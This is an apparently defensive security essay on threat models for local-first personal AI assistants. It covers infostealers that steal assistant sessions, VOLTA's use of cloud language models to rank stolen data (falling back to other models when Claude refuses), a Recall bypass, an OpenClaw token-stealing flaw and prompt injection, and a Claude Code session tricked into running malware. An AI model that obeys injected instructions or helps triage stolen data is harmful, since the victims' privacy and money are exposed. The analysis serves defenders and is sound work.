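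Gen also detected Amatera and Remus, two infostealers that target AI tools, among tens of thousands of its users over three months. The count covers detections rather than successful thefts, and the two groups of users may overlap. Most of the targeted tools were for programmers, so the count is a poor guide to how often criminals steal a personal assistant's records.

Some later malware targets products that ordinary consumers use. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) describes a module for eight tools, including the ChatGPT desktop app. In October, Coker's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026) reported Symantec's finding that Aoki had begun to steal login sessions for Claude's desktop app and ChatGPT. Boero's *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (2026) describes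 similar malware called Aokigahara, which may belong to the same family as Aoki, so the two reports shouldn't count as separate evidence. No one had confirmed that Aokigahara's operators resold the data or used it for extortion.

Many of these thieves probably aren't interested in anyone's health. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that criminals were using stolen sessions to consume computing that the account's owner had paid for. A criminal with files from ten thousand laptops also has no time to read them.

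An attacker can use a language model to read stolen data instead of reading it themselves. Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026) describes VOLTA, an infostealer analysed by researchers at Cisco Talos. VOLTA gathers passwords and login sessions, then uses the sessions to search the victim's Gmail for receipts and download food-delivery orders. It sends the results to a cloud model through OpenRouter and instructs the model to rank the victim's assets by how easily they could be turned into money. If Claude Opus 4.6 refuses, VOLTA tries two other models.

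VOLTA works even if the victim has no assistant, but it makes an assistant's contents more valuable to a thief. The woman's records would connect her address, her absence on the 9th and 10th, and her medical appointment. Until recently, a criminal would have read that far only if she had already caught their interest.

### What an attacker with root still can't get

Some data survives even a full compromise, under conditions that are easy to overlook.

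| What survives | When it survives | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that hardware will use but not export | After the attacker loses access to the device | While the attacker can still direct the hardware |
| Records on a stolen device that is switched off | If the thief doesn't know the passcode | If malware was already copying records before the theft |
| Records that the user has deleted | If no backup, index or memory note keeps a copy | If the attacker copied them earlier |
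| Records held only by somebody else | If the device has no open session that reaches them | If the attacker can use a saved login |

Storage encryption is meant to protect data on a stolen device. According to the Android Open Source Project, it keeps a thief from reading the user's data without the user's lock-screen passcode. The protection is strongest when the device is off. Once the owner has unlocked the phone after a restart, many of its encryption keys stay in memory even when the screen is locked, so an attacker with the right tools may be able to read more of the data.

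Deleting records before an attacker gains access protects them however skilled the attacker is. If an assistant keeps records for $R$ days and an attacker has access for $T$ days, the attacker can copy about $R+T$ days of records. Malware that stays for 14 days can collect 3,664 days of mail from a ten-year archive, but only 104 from an assistant that keeps 90 days, a reduction of 97%. The drawback is that if a user's doctor asks how her blood pressure has changed since last year, the assistant no longer has the older readings.

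A message that the user deletes from the mailbox may remain in a search index, in the agent's memory or in an old prompt. A designer who offers deletion has to remove it from all of these places.

Records held elsewhere are less safe than they seem, as VOLTA's searches of Gmail demonstrate. An attacker on the woman's laptop can't reach her hospital file if she has to log in each time she opens it, but can read it if her assistant stays logged in to the hospital's website for convenience.

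### Microsoft Recall, rebuilt

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes how the second version of Recall tries to protect private records from other software on the same computer. Recall encrypts every snapshot of the screen, and a security chip protects the keys. Only code in an enclave can use the keys. An enclave is a part of memory that software beneath Windows isolates from Windows itself. Microsoft claims that this isolation holds even against administrators and the kernel.

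If that claim is right, something other than the operating system enforces part of the guarantee, and the argument that root access voids it no longer covers the stored snapshots. Recall searches them inside the enclave and releases only what the user requests. The user has to identify herself through Windows Hello, normally by face or fingerprint, and again after a time limit. Recall also limits how quickly a program can make requests.

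However, the user has to see the results. The program that displays them runs outside the enclave, and Microsoft describes it as untrusted.

Security researcher Alexander Hagenah attacked this program in 2026. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that he inserted his own code into it from an account without administrator rights. Once the user had authenticated, his tool could collect decrypted screenshots and the text in them. He did not break the encryption, and he called the enclave "rock solid".

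Hagenah reported this on 6 March, and Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying the behaviour was within Recall's documented design. That is partly fair, because the 2024 document does put the display outside the enclave. But the same document presents the enclave as protection against malware on the machine, and the time limit as a restriction on malware that tries to "ride along" with the user's login, as Hagenah's tool did. A company can exclude malware that runs as the user from its threat model, but it shouldn't advertise protection against such malware without explaining the limits of that protection.

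He could also delete Recall's data without authenticating, and extract screenshots and some metadata without Windows Hello. These findings are harder to reconcile with the design, because Microsoft had written that snapshots were available only after authentication. iTnews doesn't report how many screenshots he could extract this way.

According to PC Gamer, a complete fix for Recall would probably mean overhauling the foundations of Windows. A personal-data assistant would be harder to fix, because it has to pass text to a model, a browser and a shop as well as to the screen. An enclave that withstood root at every step would need its own control of the display, keyboard and network connection, which would make it in effect a second computer.

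### Why device attestation doesn't help the user

With device attestation, secure hardware in a phone or laptop signs a statement about the device, and someone else checks the statement. The woman's laptop checks a protected server in much the same way, using software that runs on a machine she trusts. But she can't rely on a program running on her own laptop to check whether that laptop is compromised.

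Key attestation lets an app's developer verify, on the developer's own server, that a key is in secure hardware. According to Android Developers Blog (2017), there is little point in checking the attestation inside the app. On an uncompromised phone, the app can ask Android directly whether the key is in secure hardware, and on a compromised one, both Android's answer and the app's own check are unreliable.

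Attestation therefore informs a remote party, which a local-first assistant may not have. A clinic's server, for example, could refuse to send records to a phone that fails the check. This protects only records that haven't reached the phone yet. If the clinic sends the woman a warning, an attacker with root can hide it from her.

The signed statement also covers too little. It typically describes how the device started, including whether it loaded an approved operating system. A service that relies on attestation will usually lock out a harmless owner who has replaced that system, but it may admit a device with spyware that exploits a flaw in the running system and leaves the approved startup files untouched. It can also miss an ordinary infostealer, which doesn't change the operating system.

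Recall uses a related check locally. If the computer hasn't started securely, its hardware won't release the keys to earlier snapshots. The check helps against someone who starts a stolen laptop with altered software, but not against malware that arrives after a normal start.

### Would the cloud be any safer?

A cloud assistant also fails on a rooted device, so this weakness is not unique to local-first software. The attacker can read the conversation on the screen or take the session cookie, a small file that a website uses to recognise a logged-in browser. PYMNTS's *Hackers Target Claude Accounts With Malware That Steals Login Sessions* notes that multifactor authentication may not stop the thief from using the cookie, because the user has already proved her identity in that session.

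Moving her health notes to a company's server therefore wouldn't protect the woman's notes from a compromised laptop, and it would add the company, its suppliers and the courts to the parties who might read them.

However, the local-first and cloud designs fail differently. A cloud provider can end a stolen session, notice that someone is using it from another country, and limit how many records it can read in an hour. Once a thief has copied a local folder, nobody can retrieve or delete the copy. But a stolen cloud session may expose everything the user has stored from all her devices, including records that were never on the infected one. Which loss is larger depends on how much data each design stores and how quickly the provider reacts, so the risk of a rooted device isn't a good reason to prefer either design.

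### What partial defences are worth

The other objection is that designers may use the exclusion as an excuse to do nothing. Real attackers are often rushed or poorly equipped, even if a perfect one would defeat every defence. VOLTA, for example, deletes itself after running. If the assistant's records open only with the user's fingerprint, malware that runs for a few minutes will often run while they are closed. To read them, it would have to stay on the machine until the user opened them, which gives security software more time to find it.

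Small changes can block a particular method of attack. *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims* (Sims, 2026) reports a policy that would stop VOLTA from bypassing Chrome's encryption. Vidar took OpenClaw's private key from an ordinary file, and a store protected by the operating system would probably have kept the key out of a general sweep for files.

Such defences may not last long. Hudson Rock expects criminals to write modules that decrypt agents' files, as they already have for Chrome. Rubín warns that encryption adds little if the key is next to the database, or if the application unlocks everything for any program running as the user. Keeping fewer records and using short-lived tokens should protect users for longer, because no new module can recover a deleted record or renew a token that the service has revoked.

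A designer should therefore add these defences without promising that they will work against root. Users can rely on the claim "We store health notes behind a separate fingerprint check", but not on "Malware can't read your health notes".

The opposite mistake is to drop a defence because it wouldn't stop the excluded adversary. By default, AllArkive's chat program has no login screen, since anyone who can run commands on the machine already has more power than a login would take away. That is true of the attacker its developers have in mind, but a service that accepts connections only from its own machine can also receive them from a web browser there, which may be displaying a stranger's page. OpenClaw had a flaw of this kind, though this doesn't establish that AllArkive has one.

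### When the assistant is the way in

Until the end of January 2026, an attacker could use a single link to take control of a computer running OpenClaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the advisory for the flaw CVE-2026-25253, OpenClaw's browser-based control page accepted a gateway address from a link. The gateway is the program that receives commands for the agent. The page immediately connected to that address and sent the user's access token to it.

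If the user clicked a malicious link or visited a malicious site, the attacker could receive the token. The attacker could then connect to the real gateway, loosen the restrictions on the agent's tools and run code on the computer. Configuring the gateway to accept connections only from the same machine didn't prevent this, because the user's browser ran on that machine and could relay the attacker's connection. The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenClaw released a fix on 30 January, after which the control page prompted the user to confirm a new address.

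The adversary in this attack could only write a link at the start, but could run code on the user's computer by the end. The ability to run code there is normally a reason to exclude an adversary from the threat model. However, a designer who judged attacks by their last step would exclude nearly every serious flaw in the assistant, since serious flaws tend to give the adversary control of the machine.

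The exclusion is therefore legitimate only if the assistant didn't let the attacker in. The designer can check this by asking whether the attacker would have gained control of the same computer if the assistant had never been installed.

| Case | Without the assistant | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Malware from a pirated game copies the assistant's files | The attacker would still have got in | No |
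| A link exploits CVE-2026-25253 | The attacker would have had no gateway to take over | Yes |
| A skill installs a password thief | The attacker would have needed another way to deliver it | Yes |
| Someone tricks the user into having the agent run malware | The user might have run it herself | Yes, for the agent's part |

The last case is based on an incident of 23 April 2026, in which the security firm Field Effect detected AMOS Stealer, a data-stealing program, running through a session of the programming agent Claude Code. The attacker had apparently deceived the user into having the agent download and run the malware. Criminals had previously spread AMOS by deceiving people without an agent, so this victim might have been infected anyway. But the agent carried out the commands, and its designer could have restricted them.

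OpenClaw's "trusted-operator model", summarised in GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), trusts anyone who has authenticated to the gateway, and trusts installed plug-ins unless they cross a separate security boundary. The software therefore treats someone who steals a token as a trusted operator. The threat model has to include token theft, because OpenClaw's rules offer little protection afterwards.

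According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), OpenClaw doesn't treat the model as trusted, and a guard is supposed to stop the model from changing protected settings. The guard was incomplete until a release in April. GitLab describes a related flaw that let a model influenced by prompt injection make lasting changes to such settings. A hostile email could have weakened the agent's defences against later attacks, although this flaw alone didn't give a stranger control of the gateway.

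Designers can more easily defend leaving rooted devices out of the threat model if they give the assistant less power than the woman has. It should run without administrator rights, in a sandbox that lets it open her mail and calendar but not install programs or alter the operating system. If an attacker then takes over the assistant through a malicious link, they get whatever it could read, but they still need another flaw to get root on the laptop.
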